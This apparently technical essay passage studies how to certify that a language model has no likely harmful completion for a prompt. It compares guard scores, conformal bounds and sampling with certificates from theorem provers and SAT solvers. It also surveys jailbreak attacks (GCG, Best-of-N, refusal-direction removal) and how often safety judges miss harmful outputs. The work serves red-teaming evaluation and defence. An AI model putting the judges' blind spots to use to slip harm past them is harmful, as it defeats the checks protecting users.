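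These rates overstate how well the score would work in a search. A guard catches a harmful response if it flags the text at any point, but a search discards the branch, and so loses the response, if the score is too low at any point along the path. A search that used the guard's threshold would therefore lose every harmful response that the guard misses and every one that it flags only after some safe-looking text.

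Lowering the threshold helps, but the chance of an error still grows with each prefix along the path. If the score wrongly discards a dangerous prefix 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, the search has an 87% chance of missing a harmful response with 200 prefixes. The errors along a path are probably related, so the true figure could be much lower.

The Streaming Content Monitor flagged only about half of harmful responses within their first 10% of tokens, which is the closest thing to a measured miss rate on prefixes. A search that relied on the monitor's output at that point would discard the other half of the harmful responses.

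Some early flags may come from the prompt instead of the response. Lenin and colleagues tested HaloGuard 2.0 after its first stage of training, before the retraining on pairs. They used 332 new pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of the pairs, both responses in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It typically flagged the harmful responses 40 tokens before the harm began. A score that depends mainly on the prompt can't guide this kind of search, because every branch of the tree has the same prompt.

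*NExT-Guard* (2026) reports a similar pattern for other guards. Human annotators marked where the harm began in 300 responses, and both Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and the largest Streaming Content Monitor tended to intervene before that point. The paper suggests that these guards react to keywords.

### Scores that predict what comes next

In reachability analysis, the value function gives the probability that a system will enter a bad state from each possible starting point. On an output tree, this probability is P(harm | s), the factor in the tighter of the two earlier bounds, and a trained network can only approximate it.

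A program can check such an approximation one prefix at a time. No score can be negative, every harmful completion must have a score of at least 1, and each prefix's score must be at least the average of its children's scores, weighted by their next-token probabilities. If these conditions hold throughout the tree, working backwards from the completions proves that no prefix's score is lower than its probability of leading to a harmful completion.

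Suppose a network gives "Sure" a score of 0.1. The harmful answer after it has a score of 1 and a next-token probability of 0.375, so the weighted average is at least 0.375. The check fails because 0.1 is below that average. But the program has to open "Sure" to discover this, and the score was supposed to let it skip that step.

Sequential Monte Carlo methods use similar predictions for sampling. They extend many partial responses at once, copying the promising ones and dropping others. Learned "twist functions" estimate how each partial response will turn out. Nazeri and colleagues describe one such method, which uses a trained predictor of harm, and note that its estimates are not guaranteed to be accurate.

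An algorithm's name can also suggest a guarantee that the score doesn't provide. A*-Decoding (Chatziveroglou, 2025) uses A* to search for solutions to mathematics problems. A reward model rates each partial solution from 0 to 1, and the heuristic is 1 minus this rating. Chatziveroglou describes the heuristic as an estimate of the solution's quality so far, not of its distance from a correct answer.

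The search adds a cost whenever the heuristic falls, so the remaining cost of a path is at least the heuristic's current value minus its final value. If every finished solution had a perfect rating, the heuristic would never exceed the remaining cost, which would make it admissible. But the costs are only changes in the reward model's ratings, so this guarantee would not show whether the solution was correct.

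The program also keeps only the first five candidates to arrive at each depth and discards the rest, whatever their ratings. This works well for finding solutions, but it could not prove that none exists. On 500 problems, a Llama model with one billion parameters solved 64.4% with this search and 26.6% with a single attempt. Limits of 10 and 20 candidates gave worse results than five, perhaps because the search divided its budget among more candidates and explored fewer of them deeply.

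### Calibration and worst cases

A score is calibrated if it is right on average. For example, 10% of the responses whose prefixes have a score of 0.1 turn out to be harmful. But an admissible bound has to hold for every prefix.

A perfectly calibrated score can fail as an upper bound. In the toy tree, 5.2% of responses are harmful, so a score of 0.052 for all three first words is calibrated. Multiplying this score by the probability of reaching "Sure" gives a supposed bound of 0.08 × 0.052 = 0.0042. That is below τ = 0.01, so the search discards "Sure" and misses the harmful answer, which has a probability of 0.03.

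The score can also be much worse for some groups of cases than it is on average. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 missed an average of 7.5% of harmful responses across 17 languages, but it missed 4.6% in English and 22.2% in Hindi. A search might rely on the 7.5% average when the model's likely harmful response is in Hindi.

Even a very low error rate can be too high for a large search. If one in 10,000 branches discarded for a low score contains a harmful completion above τ, a search that discards 100,000 branches this way makes 10 errors on average. Keeping the expected number of errors at 0.05, which guarantees at most a 5% chance of any error, would require a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. To show this rate with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, a tester would have to exhaustively search six million randomly chosen discarded branches and find no errors.

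Researchers can train a network to underestimate less often by penalising underestimates more heavily than overestimates, but this doesn't rule underestimates out. A safer approach is to have the network output the settings of a formula that gives a valid bound for every possible setting. Bad settings make the bound looser but never wrong. For free-form harm, however, the only such formula the search already has is the reach probability, which has no settings.

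### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a learned score into a bound that holds with a stated probability. The tester collects calibration prefixes for which the true value M(s) is known, and divides each true value by its score. If the largest ratio among 9,999 prefixes is 8, the tester multiplies every score by 8. For a new prefix from the same source, the chance that the adjusted score is below the true value is at most 1 in 10,000.

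This guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the network, though a poor network produces a larger multiplier and a looser bound. But finding the true value of each calibration prefix requires a complete search below it, and the tester would need about two million such prefixes to reduce the chance of error to 5 × 10⁻⁷.

Conformal prediction also requires the new prefixes to be interchangeable with the calibration prefixes, as if they had been shuffled together. A guided search violates this because it chooses which prefixes to examine. If the calibration prefixes came from ordinary responses, most would be likely openings, while the search spends much of its time on unlikely ones.

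The search also discards the prefixes with the lowest scores, and these scores tend to include the underestimates. Suppose it scores a million prefixes and 100 of the scores are too low, so the error rate is 1 in 10,000, as promised. If the search discards the 10,000 prefixes with the lowest scores, all 100 errors could be among them, which would make the error rate among the discarded prefixes 1 in 100. Davidov and colleagues gave a similar warning about selecting the prompts with the highest predicted bounds.

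### Sampling the discarded branches

A tester can avoid this selection problem by randomly sampling the discarded branches after the search has chosen them. This gives a mixed certificate, in which the search exhaustively checks the likely part of the tree and the random samples bound the harm in the rest.

Let D be the total probability of everything the search discarded or left unresolved. To draw a sample from this part, the program picks a discarded branch with a chance proportional to its reach probability, then lets the model finish the response under the usual decoding rule. If the judge labels n such samples harmless, the rule of three limits the harmful share of this part to 3/n, with 95% confidence. This gives

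H ≤ harmful mass found by the search + D × 3/n

Suppose the search has judged responses that make up 98% of the probability and found no harm, so D is 0.02. If 3,000 samples from the discarded part are all harmless, H is at most 0.02 × 0.001 = 2 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching the same bound by sampling from the whole model would take 150,000 harmless responses.

The saving depends entirely on how much the search resolves. The table assumes 3,000 harmless samples from the discarded part and no harm in the rest. The value 0.178 is BEAVER's average gap for Qwen3-4B on the toxicity task at its lowest tolerance.

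| Discarded probability D | Bound on H | Ordinary samples needed for the same bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 150,000 |
| 0.178 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | about 17,000 |
| 0.9 | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | about 3,300 |

A mixed certificate is hardly better than ordinary sampling for long responses, where the search leaves nearly all the probability unresolved. It is most useful for short responses and for decoding rules that concentrate the probability on a few paths.

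BEAVER would need a small change to support this method. It adds the probability of dropped tokens to a single running total, which is enough for its bounds but doesn't record where the tokens were dropped. It would have to store each prefix at which it dropped tokens, along with the tokens it kept there. It could then rerun the model on that prefix and sample from the dropped tokens.

The tester must also fix the discarded part before drawing the samples. If the search later discards different branches, the tester needs new samples. The method still gives a limit when a sample is harmful. With one harmful sample in 3,000, the 95% limit in the first example rises from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the tester has a harmful response to examine.

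Finishing the search is usually the better way to determine whether a likely harmful completion exists. If the discarded part has total probability D, fewer than D/τ of its prefixes at any given length can have a probability above τ. With D = 0.02, τ = 10⁻⁴ and a maximum length of L = 200 tokens, a search could finish checking this part in fewer than 40,000 passes, with no chance of error. Sampling would take 600 responses from the same part, or up to 120,000 passes, and would still leave a 5% chance of error.

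Sampling can also reveal that a score has caused the search to discard branches containing harmful responses. In the toy tree, the score that treated every "Sorry" prefix as safe caused the search to discard 0.90 of the probability. About 0.67% of the responses in the discarded part are harmful, so 450 samples from it have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful response.

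## What does proof search teach about trusting a negative answer?

Searching for a mathematical proof has the same imbalance as searching for a harmful completion. A proof is easy to check once found, but a search that finds nothing may have missed one. A few kinds of prover can still justify concluding that no proof exists.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a language precise enough for a computer to check. In Lean, one of the most widely used, the user states a theorem and then gives commands called tactics. A tactic either proves the current goal or replaces it with simpler ones. For example, a tactic can split the goal of proving two claims into a separate goal for each. The tactics together build a complete formal proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows Lean's logical rules.

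The kernel's check doesn't depend on where the proof came from, so a buggy tactic or a language model's wrong guess can't get a false theorem accepted. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) treats everything outside the kernel as untrusted and puts the kernel's size at about 5,000 lines of code. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which no human reviews the proofs. The reviewer checks only that the kernel accepted the proof and that the theorem states what was intended.

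Kernels have had bugs too, so an important proof gets several checks. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) describes the checks on the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Lean's kernel rechecked all 175,187 modules, and a separately written kernel checked almost 1.5 million declarations without an error. Two other tools compared the theorem with an isolated statement of the hypothesis to make sure the proof was of the right statement.

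A proof that the kernel accepts corresponds to a witness, since the validity of each is independent of the search that found it. Red teaming also requires showing that no witness exists, and in mathematics such negative results are often much harder to establish. For example, the schoolbook method for multiplying two 3 × 3 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2 uses 27 multiplications of pairs of numbers. A method from 1976 uses only 23, which anyone can confirm by working through it. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) proves that no method can use fewer, and that proof took a large computation.

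### Provers that try only some steps

Many recent provers use a language model to propose tactics. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) describes a program that builds a graph of goals. Each tactic turns a goal into a group of subgoals, and the program must prove all of them. It repeatedly selects promising goals, expands them with the model's suggestions and updates its estimates for the goals above them. *BFS-Prover* (2025) uses a simpler best-first search and adjusts its ranking for length so that it explores longer proofs. AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind (2024), combines a language model with AlphaZero, the learning algorithm that mastered chess and Go. Some newer systems have a general-purpose model write a whole proof and revise it using Lean's error messages.

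Someone could write any number of tactics for a goal, but these programs try only the ones their model proposes. If the model never proposes a necessary step, the program can exhaust its graph and still miss the proof. BFS-Prover proved 72.95% of the problems in the MiniF2F test set, which come mostly from mathematics competitions. Later provers have proved nearly all of the rest, so BFS-Prover's failures were poor evidence that the statements were unprovable.

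An output tree that keeps only the most likely tokens has a similar gap, but the tester can count the dropped tokens' probability as unresolved mass. A prover has no such figure for the tactics its model didn't propose.

### Rules that hide proofs

*Aesop* (Limperg and From, 2023) presents a Lean tactic that searches for proofs using a fixed set of rules chosen by the user. The tactic classes each goal as proved, stuck or unknown. A goal is stuck when the tactic has tried every applicable rule and none has led to a proof. A stuck goal can't be proved with the given rules, but it might be easy to prove with others.

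To save time, users can mark a rule as safe. Once a safe rule succeeds on a goal, Aesop never tries another rule on that goal. This is harmless as long as the rule turns every provable goal into goals that are also provable.

Limperg gives an example of a rule that shouldn't be labeled safe. Two joined lists are non-empty if the first one is non-empty, or if the second one is. If a user turns the fact about the first list into a safe rule, Aesop will always try to show that the first list is non-empty and will never try the second. When only the second list has anything in it, the joined list is non-empty, but Aesop can't prove it.

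A more extreme case uses the principle that anything follows from a false statement. If a user marks this principle as a safe rule and Aesop tries it first, Aesop can replace the goal "2 is even" with the goal of proving a falsehood. Aesop then stops and reports that it failed "after exhaustive search".

The kernel still checks whatever Aesop finds, so a wrong label can't make Lean accept a false theorem and can only make Aesop miss proofs. Similarly, a search that discards a branch because of its low harm score can miss a likely harmful completion.

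Whether a rule is safe depends on the other rules. Limperg and From point out that splitting "P and Q" into two goals stops being safe if the user adds a rule that proves "P and Q" directly but there is no way to prove P and Q separately. Similarly, whether a discard is valid depends on the judge. A search that checks for listed email addresses may correctly discard a prefix, then need to reopen it when someone adds an address to the list.

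### When an exhausted search proves something

Vampire is an automatic prover for first-order logic, a formal language for statements about all objects or about the existence of an object. To prove a conjecture, Vampire adds the assumption that it is false to the axioms and looks for a contradiction, called a refutation. In a small example in Kovács and Voronkov's *First-Order Theorem Proving and VAMPIRE*, the program generated 203 formulas while finding a proof that contains only 26.

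Vampire first turns the formulas into clauses, which are lists of alternatives where at least one must be true. It then derives new clauses from old ones. For instance, it can derive "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". A contradiction appears as the empty clause, which can't be true because it has no alternatives.

Two conditions make a failed search informative. The inference rules must be complete, so that they can derive the empty clause from any contradictory set of clauses. The search must also be fair, which means that it never postpones a possible inference forever. Kovács and Voronkov describe three ways such a search can end in practice:

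- It derives the empty clause, which proves the conjecture.
- It has no new clauses left to derive and has not produced the empty clause. The set is now saturated, and the conjecture does not follow from the axioms.
- It runs out of time or memory, and the answer is unknown.

Saturation corresponds to a closed search over an output tree. Kovács and Voronkov note that when Vampire reaches a negative answer by saturation, the saturated set is the only evidence for it.

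Vampire can delete some clauses without losing this guarantee. If one clause says that every whole number is even or odd, the clause "7 is even or odd or prime" is redundant, and Vampire can drop it. Vampire can also drop clauses because they are too large or because it estimates that it won't reach them before the time limit, but these clauses may be essential to a refutation. If the search is exhausted after Vampire has dropped a clause that isn't redundant, it prints "Refutation not found, incomplete strategy" instead of reporting that no refutation exists.

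Kovács and Voronkov show why the warning matters. They ran Vampire on a very hard problem, using several strategies in turn. The first ran out of time, the second ended with the warning about incompleteness, and the third found a refutation, all in 0.816 seconds. If the second strategy had reported that there was no refutation, it would have been wrong.

No single strategy is reliable. In the largest category of problems that Kovács and Voronkov tested, 193 strategies together solved 4,596 problems, but the best one solved only 2,866.

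An incomplete search can also end very quickly. In a July 2026 competition log from TPTP, which maintains a library of test problems for provers, at least 15 of Vampire's strategies each stopped within 0.003 seconds on one problem and gave the same warning. Boa's block list could also empty the queue early by removing most of the tree. If Boa followed Vampire's practice, it would report a search as incomplete whenever it had discarded a prefix that could still lead to a qualifying response.

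### Infinite searches and finite ones

A complete prover still can't settle every question, because first-order logic is complete but undecidable, according to course slides from EPFL. If a conjecture follows from the axioms, a fair and complete search will eventually find a proof. If it doesn't follow, the search may saturate or run forever. For example, given the axioms that 0 is a number and that adding 1 to a number gives another number, a prover could keep deriving new numbers without end. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every conjecture, whether it follows from the axioms.

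A capped output tree is finite, so a search over it always ends, given enough time. A program could therefore in principle answer every question about the tree, which gives the tester an advantage over the user of a first-order prover.

Mathematicians also restrict infinite problems to finite ranges. A whole number is powerful if it is divisible by the square of each of its prime factors, as 8 and 9 are. Erdős, Mollin and Walsh conjectured that three consecutive numbers are never all powerful. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) proves that no counterexample exists below 10¹⁴. It divides the work into chunks, recorded in 3,524 certificates that Lean's kernel can check one at a time. A separate Python program calculates the expected results, and a certificate passes only if the two programs' results match.

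The proof leaves larger numbers open, just as a closed search at a given τ leaves less likely completions open.

### How SAT solvers justify "no"

SAT solvers have the most developed certificates for negative answers. Consider a formula with two true-or-false variables, a and b, and four clauses:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

If a were false, clause 1 would require b to be true and clause 2 would require it to be false. So a must be true, and the solver can add this as clause 5. Clause 3 then requires b to be true and clause 4 requires it to be false. These two steps prove that no choice of values satisfies all the clauses.

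A DRAT certificate is a list of such steps, ending with the empty clause. A checker tests each new clause by assuming it is false and following the forced values until they conflict. DRAT also permits some clauses that don't follow from the formula, as long as adding them can't make a solvable formula unsolvable. The solver can also record deletions, so the checker has fewer clauses to work with.

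With DRAT, the checker has to work out which earlier clauses produce each conflict. A newer format, LRAT, lists those clauses. In the example, it would list clauses 1 and 2 for the first step and clauses 5, 3 and 4 for the second. The checker then doesn't have to search, so it can be simple enough for someone to prove it correct.

Lean uses LRAT in a tactic called bv_decide, which handles statements about binary numbers of a fixed length. The tactic turns the negation of the statement into a formula and sends it to an outside SAT solver. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, those values are a counterexample to the statement. If it finds none, it returns an LRAT certificate, which Lean verifies with a checker that its developers have proved correct.

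Lean runs this checker as compiled code to save time, so the result also depends on the compiler. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* relies on compiled code for its first proof. It also reports that Lean accepted a proof of a false statement when a toy checker's compiled version came from an out-of-date definition. The paper gives a second proof in which the kernel performs every check.

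Certificates of this kind can be enormous. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied whether you can colour each whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, share a colour. They found a colouring that works for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, which anyone can check, and proved that none works for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. The DRAT proof took up almost 200 terabytes. They published a 68-gigabyte file from which others can reconstruct it.

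The alternative is to rely on the solver itself. Kovács and Voronkov recall that a prover called E-SETHEO beat Vampire at the 1999 world championship, but the organisers later disqualified it because one of its components was unsound. Running two solvers provides some protection. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026) describes earlier work in which the solvers Z3 and CVC5 gave the same answer to all 363 queries. But each has hundreds of thousands of lines of unverified code, and both depended on the same Python program to state the problem, so a mistake in that program could have led both to the same wrong answer.

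### Proving the opposite

A prover can also look for a proof that the statement is false. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof to prove or disprove millions of statements. If it proves the negation, the kernel can check that proof like any other, and nobody needs to examine the failed attempts to prove the original statement. Vampire can similarly look for a small example that satisfies the axioms but not the conjecture. *The Vampire Diary* (Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues, 2025) notes that this can end futile searches early.

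This doesn't work for every question, because some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms. For example, the axioms for groups, a basic structure in algebra, don't settle whether the order of multiplication matters, because it matters in some groups and not in others.

For a capped output tree, exactly one of the two answers is true. The tester can sometimes prove that no likely harmful completion exists without examining every branch. Suppose the judge has labelled a set of completions harmless and their total probability is more than 1 − τ. All other completions then have a total probability below τ, so no harmful completion can reach τ.

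In the toy tree, the probabilities of the plain refusal (0.89) and the harmless answer after "Sure" (0.05) total 0.94. At τ = 0.07, these two completions are a full proof, because only 0.06 remains.

This shortcut rarely helps at low thresholds. At τ = 10⁻⁴, the harmless completions would have to cover more than 99.99% of the probability, which is not possible for most long responses. In those cases, the tester needs a record of the whole search.

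### What a red-teaming certificate would contain

A certificate for a closed search could follow the same pattern as one from a SAT solver. It would contain:

- **The claim.** This identifies the exact model weights, prompt, decoding rule, judge, length cap L and threshold τ.
- **The tree.** This lists every prefix that the search expanded and every completion that it sent to the judge.
- **The probabilities.** Each listed prefix and completion has its reach probability, with the next-token probabilities used to calculate it.
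- **The verdicts.** Each judged completion has the judge's label.
- **The discards.** Each branch that the search left unopened has a reason that a checker can test.

Here is the certificate for the toy tree at τ = 0.05:

| Prefix or completion | μ | What the search did | Reason or verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 1 | expanded | |
| "Sorry" | 0.90 | expanded | |
| plain refusal | 0.89 | judged | harmless |
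| harmful turn after the refusal | 0.006 | discarded | μ below τ |
| harmless turn after the refusal | 0.004 | discarded | μ below τ |
| "Sure" | 0.08 | expanded | |
| harmless answer | 0.05 | judged | harmless |
| harmful answer | 0.03 | discarded | μ below τ |
| "Well" | 0.02 | discarded | μ below τ |

An independent checker would start at the root and run the model on each expanded prefix. It would confirm the probabilities, allowing for small differences between computers, and check that every possible next token was either listed or covered by a discard. It would then rerun the judge on the two completions and test the four discards. If everything passed, the earlier proof would apply, and the checker would not need to know how the search chose its order.

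The reason for discarding a branch has to establish an upper bound. A checker can confirm that μ is below τ by multiplying probabilities. If the reason is that too few tokens remain to complete a listed address, the checker can count them. But if the search discards "Sure" because a classifier gave it a harm score of 0.01, running the classifier again and getting 0.01 doesn't show that every likely completion after "Sure" is harmless. Without a proof that the score is an upper bound, the certificate has to list the branch as unresolved.

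For a fixed threshold, the certificate could be small. Storing a prefix as a link to its parent, a token and a probability takes about 16 bytes, so the 2 million prefixes that a search might expand at τ = 10⁻⁴ and L = 200 would take about 32 megabytes. The certificate can cover all the discarded tokens with the rule that every unlisted child has a reach probability below τ, which the checker can confirm when it runs the model on the parent. Listing the discarded tokens separately would require up to 300 billion entries for a vocabulary of 150,000.

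Most of the resources needed for checking therefore go to running the model rather than storing the certificate. A language model can calculate the next-token probabilities at every position in an existing text in one pass, so the checker can verify a whole path at once, while the search had to extend it token by token. The checker can also skip any sample continuations that a guided search such as Boa used to score prefixes. But if the search used only μ(s), checking the certificate amounts to repeating the search with a simpler program.

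Checking a random part of the certificate would save computation but provide much less assurance. If one of 2 million entries is wrong, a checker that tests a random 1% of them has only a 1% chance of finding it, and one wrong discard can hide the only witness.

The checker also needs to be correct. *Keel* (2026) presents a proof checker for small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. Each program comes with a proof that it is safe to run, and Keel's time and memory use grows only in proportion to the size of that proof. A machine-checked proof shows that Keel itself is correct. A similar checker could let an outside auditor test a developer's red-teaming certificate without relying on the developer's search program. The auditor would still need to run the model and the judge, so a developer that kept its weights secret would have to provide another way to verify the probabilities.

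## What does a finished certificate leave uncovered?

A certificate applies to one set of weights, one prompt, one decoding rule, one judge and one length cap. Even if the search was flawless, the model can still cause harm in use, because the product may differ from that setup or the judge may have labeled a harmful completion harmless.

### The judge's mistakes

If the judge flags a harmless completion, a person can read it and reject it as a witness, but if the judge passes a harmful one, the search ends and nobody has a reason to look again.

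Judges differ widely in how much they miss. Wan and colleagues ran eight of them on the same 1,040 responses, which two Llama models gave under the GCG attack. One of the researchers had labelled 48 of the responses harmful. Four of the judges compared with these labels as follows:

| Judge | Harmful responses missed, out of 48 | Harmless responses flagged, out of 992 |
|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
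| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

The HarmBench classifier raises the fewest false alarms, which suits a researcher who wants to claim a successful attack. But a certificate that relied on it would miss nearly half of the harmful completions. Most of its misses were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. Llama Guard 3 would be the better choice for a certificate, though the evidence is limited to 48 cases and one annotator.

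In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) checked a group of automated judges against human labels and found that the judges tended to label safe responses unsafe. That error makes a model look riskier than it is, but it doesn't make a certificate false. They also excluded one of their twelve attacks from the results because of a limitation in the judges.

Some checks are more favourable. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that its judge agreed with the researchers on 91% of 80 responses, which they had picked to be difficult. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which tests models that process sound and video, five judges agreed pairwise 89.1% of the time. Their majority vote on harm differed from that of three human annotators in 39 of 500 cases, most of them borderline. Performance also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently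 Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges recognise violent content fairly well but are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results. It tested four judges on responses to five attacks, and on a balanced set of 2,746 responses their accuracy was only slightly better than chance. Combining judges did not help much, because for some types of request they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer. However, the researchers used only responses that another judge had already flagged. This excluded obvious refusals, so the judges would do better on a typical set of completions. It also excluded harmful responses that the other judge had missed.

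### Why a long search collects false alarms

The other judge in that study had flagged 6,642 responses. By the paper's counts, human readers rated 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless, so 78% of the flags were false alarms. (The text attaches the 78% to the harmful responses, but it also reports that each step up the five-point harm scale had fewer responses, which would cap the harmful share at 60%.)

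We should expect a high share of false alarms when real harm is rare. Suppose a judge flags every harmful completion and 1.4% of harmless ones. If 1% of completions are harmful, 58% of its flags are false, and if only 0.01% are harmful, more than 99% are false. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a similar result for mathematics problems, showing that the more attempts a model needs before a checker accepts an answer, the more likely that answer is to be wrong.

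*Escaping Alignment* (2026) audited a judge on the 20 prompts that were hardest to jailbreak and found that nearly all the flagged responses were false alarms, which made up about 1.4% of completions. At that rate, a search that judges 500 harmless completions has a 99.9% chance of reporting at least one false witness, if the errors are independent.

Errors in judging which outputs are harmful can distort comparisons between attacks. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, ranked strongest before a correction for false alarms and weakest after it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an attack that repeatedly samples responses to unchanged requests. It succeeded on 100% of requests when judged by a list of refusal phrases, 50% when judged by a model and about 42% in an informal manual review.

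Judge errors do not always affect repeated sampling more than single attempts. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when the judge flagged only one of many samples in a run, the flag was correct 54% of the time. But most runs had several flagged responses. If each of three flags has a 54% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one is correct.

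For an existence certificate, people can replace the judge altogether. At τ = 0.01 they would read at most 100 completions, and usually far fewer for long responses. A bound on the harm mass H depends on far more completions, so people can't replace the judge altogether there.

A judge that is itself a language model may also give different verdicts on the same text if it samples its answers. *The Great Pretender* (2026) recommends asking such a judge several times and counting a jailbreak only if every verdict is "harmful". That is sensible for showing that an attack works, but a certificate needs the opposite rule, in which one "harmful" verdict is enough. If a judge flags a borderline response 70% of the time, three calls will all flag it 34% of the time, and at least one will flag it 97% of the time.

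### Other decoding rules and other weights

Wadhwa and colleagues state that BEAVER's guarantees hold for the verified weights at temperature 1, not for other decoding settings. In the toy tree, the most likely harmful completion has a probability of 0.03 at temperature 1, so a certificate at τ = 0.05 is correct. At temperature 2, "Sure" and the harmful answer after it both become more likely, which raises that completion's probability to 0.09, above the threshold. Lin and colleagues found that the decoding rule changes how often Boa finds harm, which suggests that such differences are common in real models.

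For short responses, a certificate for the full distribution also gives a weaker but useful bound for top-p decoding at the same temperature. The tokens that top-p keeps hold at least p of the probability, so rescaling multiplies each one's probability by at most 1/p. Over L tokens, the completion's probability grows by a factor of at most 1/p^L. With p = 0.9 and 16 tokens, that factor is 5.4, so a certificate at τ = 0.01 for the full distribution also proves that no harmful completion reaches a probability of 0.054 under top-p. With 200 tokens, the factor is 1.4 billion, and the certificate gives no useful bound for top-p.

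A certificate doesn't limit how likely harmful completions can become once the weights change. Wan and colleagues tested models after removing the internal direction associated with refusal. Depending on the judge and the model, the success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than with the GCG attack. Anyone who downloads an open model can make changes like this, and ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights too. Small changes in token probabilities compound over a long response. If fine-tuning makes each token of a 200-token harmful answer 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times as likely. The developer therefore has to run the search again after every update.

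### Probabilities that change between runs

A model does not always compute the same probabilities, even with the same weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. A graphics processor (GPU) may add numbers in a different order depending on how many prompts it is processing at once.

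In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. They ran four models on four types of GPU, placed each test question in batches of 2 to 16 prompts, and repeated every configuration 50 times. For about 90% of the token probabilities they recorded, the highest and lowest values differed by less than 0.01 percentage points. For about 1%, the difference reached 5 percentage points. Larger batches caused more variation, while the type of GPU and the size of the model made little difference.

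Most of the stable probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The scores behind them varied about as much as any others, but near 0 and 1 softmax turns such variation into very small changes in probability. This apparent stability is slightly misleading for a search, because reach probabilities are products of token probabilities. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.0011, the absolute change is tiny, but every completion through that token becomes 10% more likely.

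The margin around τ should therefore be a factor. If no score shifts by more than δ between runs, no token's probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2δ), and a prefix of n tokens changes by at most e^(2δn). A search can allow for this by discarding a prefix only if

μ(s) × e^(2δn) < τ

The factor depends heavily on δ and on length:

| Largest shift in a score, δ | Factor at 16 tokens | Factor at 200 tokens |
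|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.03 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

A 5-point swing around a probability of 0.5 corresponds to a δ of about 0.1. A margin that allowed every token to vary as much as the least stable 1% would therefore be useless for long responses. Typical variation is much smaller. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports an average standard deviation of the top token's probability of about 0.002 to 0.005 in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and below 0.001 in FP16, a more precise one.

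If every token in a 200-token completion becomes 0.5% more likely, the completion becomes 2.7 times as likely. Unlikely tokens can shift by more, but a completion with probability of at least 10⁻⁴ can contain no more than four tokens with probability 0.1 or less. If each of those shifted by the factor for δ = 0.1, together they would multiply the completion's probability by another 2.2. A tenfold margin covers both increases, so a tester who wants a certificate at 10⁻⁴ could search down to 10⁻⁵. In BEAVER's experiments, a tenfold lower tolerance took five to seven times as many passes.

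That margin is an engineering judgement, because fifty runs can't establish the largest shift that will ever occur. Multiplying by a factor also doesn't help with truncation, since a token just outside the top k in one run may be inside it in the next, and its probability then jumps from zero. To cover this, the search would have to keep every token close to the cut-off.

Removing the variation would be cleaner. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that software for running models has begun to adopt routines whose results do not depend on the batch, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes systems that produce bit-for-bit identical outputs, though with some drawbacks. A certificate could then be exact for that software and hardware. The product would have to use the same setup, and so would the judge if it is a neural network, since variation can also push a score near its threshold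 to the other side.

Wadhwa and colleagues report that some counts differed by up to two prompts when they repeated a BEAVER experiment with larger limits. They attribute this partly to variation in the log probabilities.

### Access to the probabilities

BEAVER needs the model's next-token probabilities, so it can be used on open models and by developers testing their own. Wadhwa and colleagues say it cannot be used on models behind an interface that returns only text. Outside testers of those models can only sample outputs.

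If an interface reveals only the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, a tester can run only a partial search. No unlisted token can be more likely than the twentieth, so the search can discard all the unlisted children of a prefix s when μ(s) times the twentieth probability is below τ. Otherwise those children stay unresolved. The tester also has to trust that the reported probabilities come from the model that customers use, and that the company adds no hidden instructions to the prompt.

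### From one prompt to many

A certificate covers only the exact wording of one prompt. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can change H by orders of magnitude, and a deployed model can receive an unlimited variety of requests. Researchers have tried to widen the guarantee in three ways.

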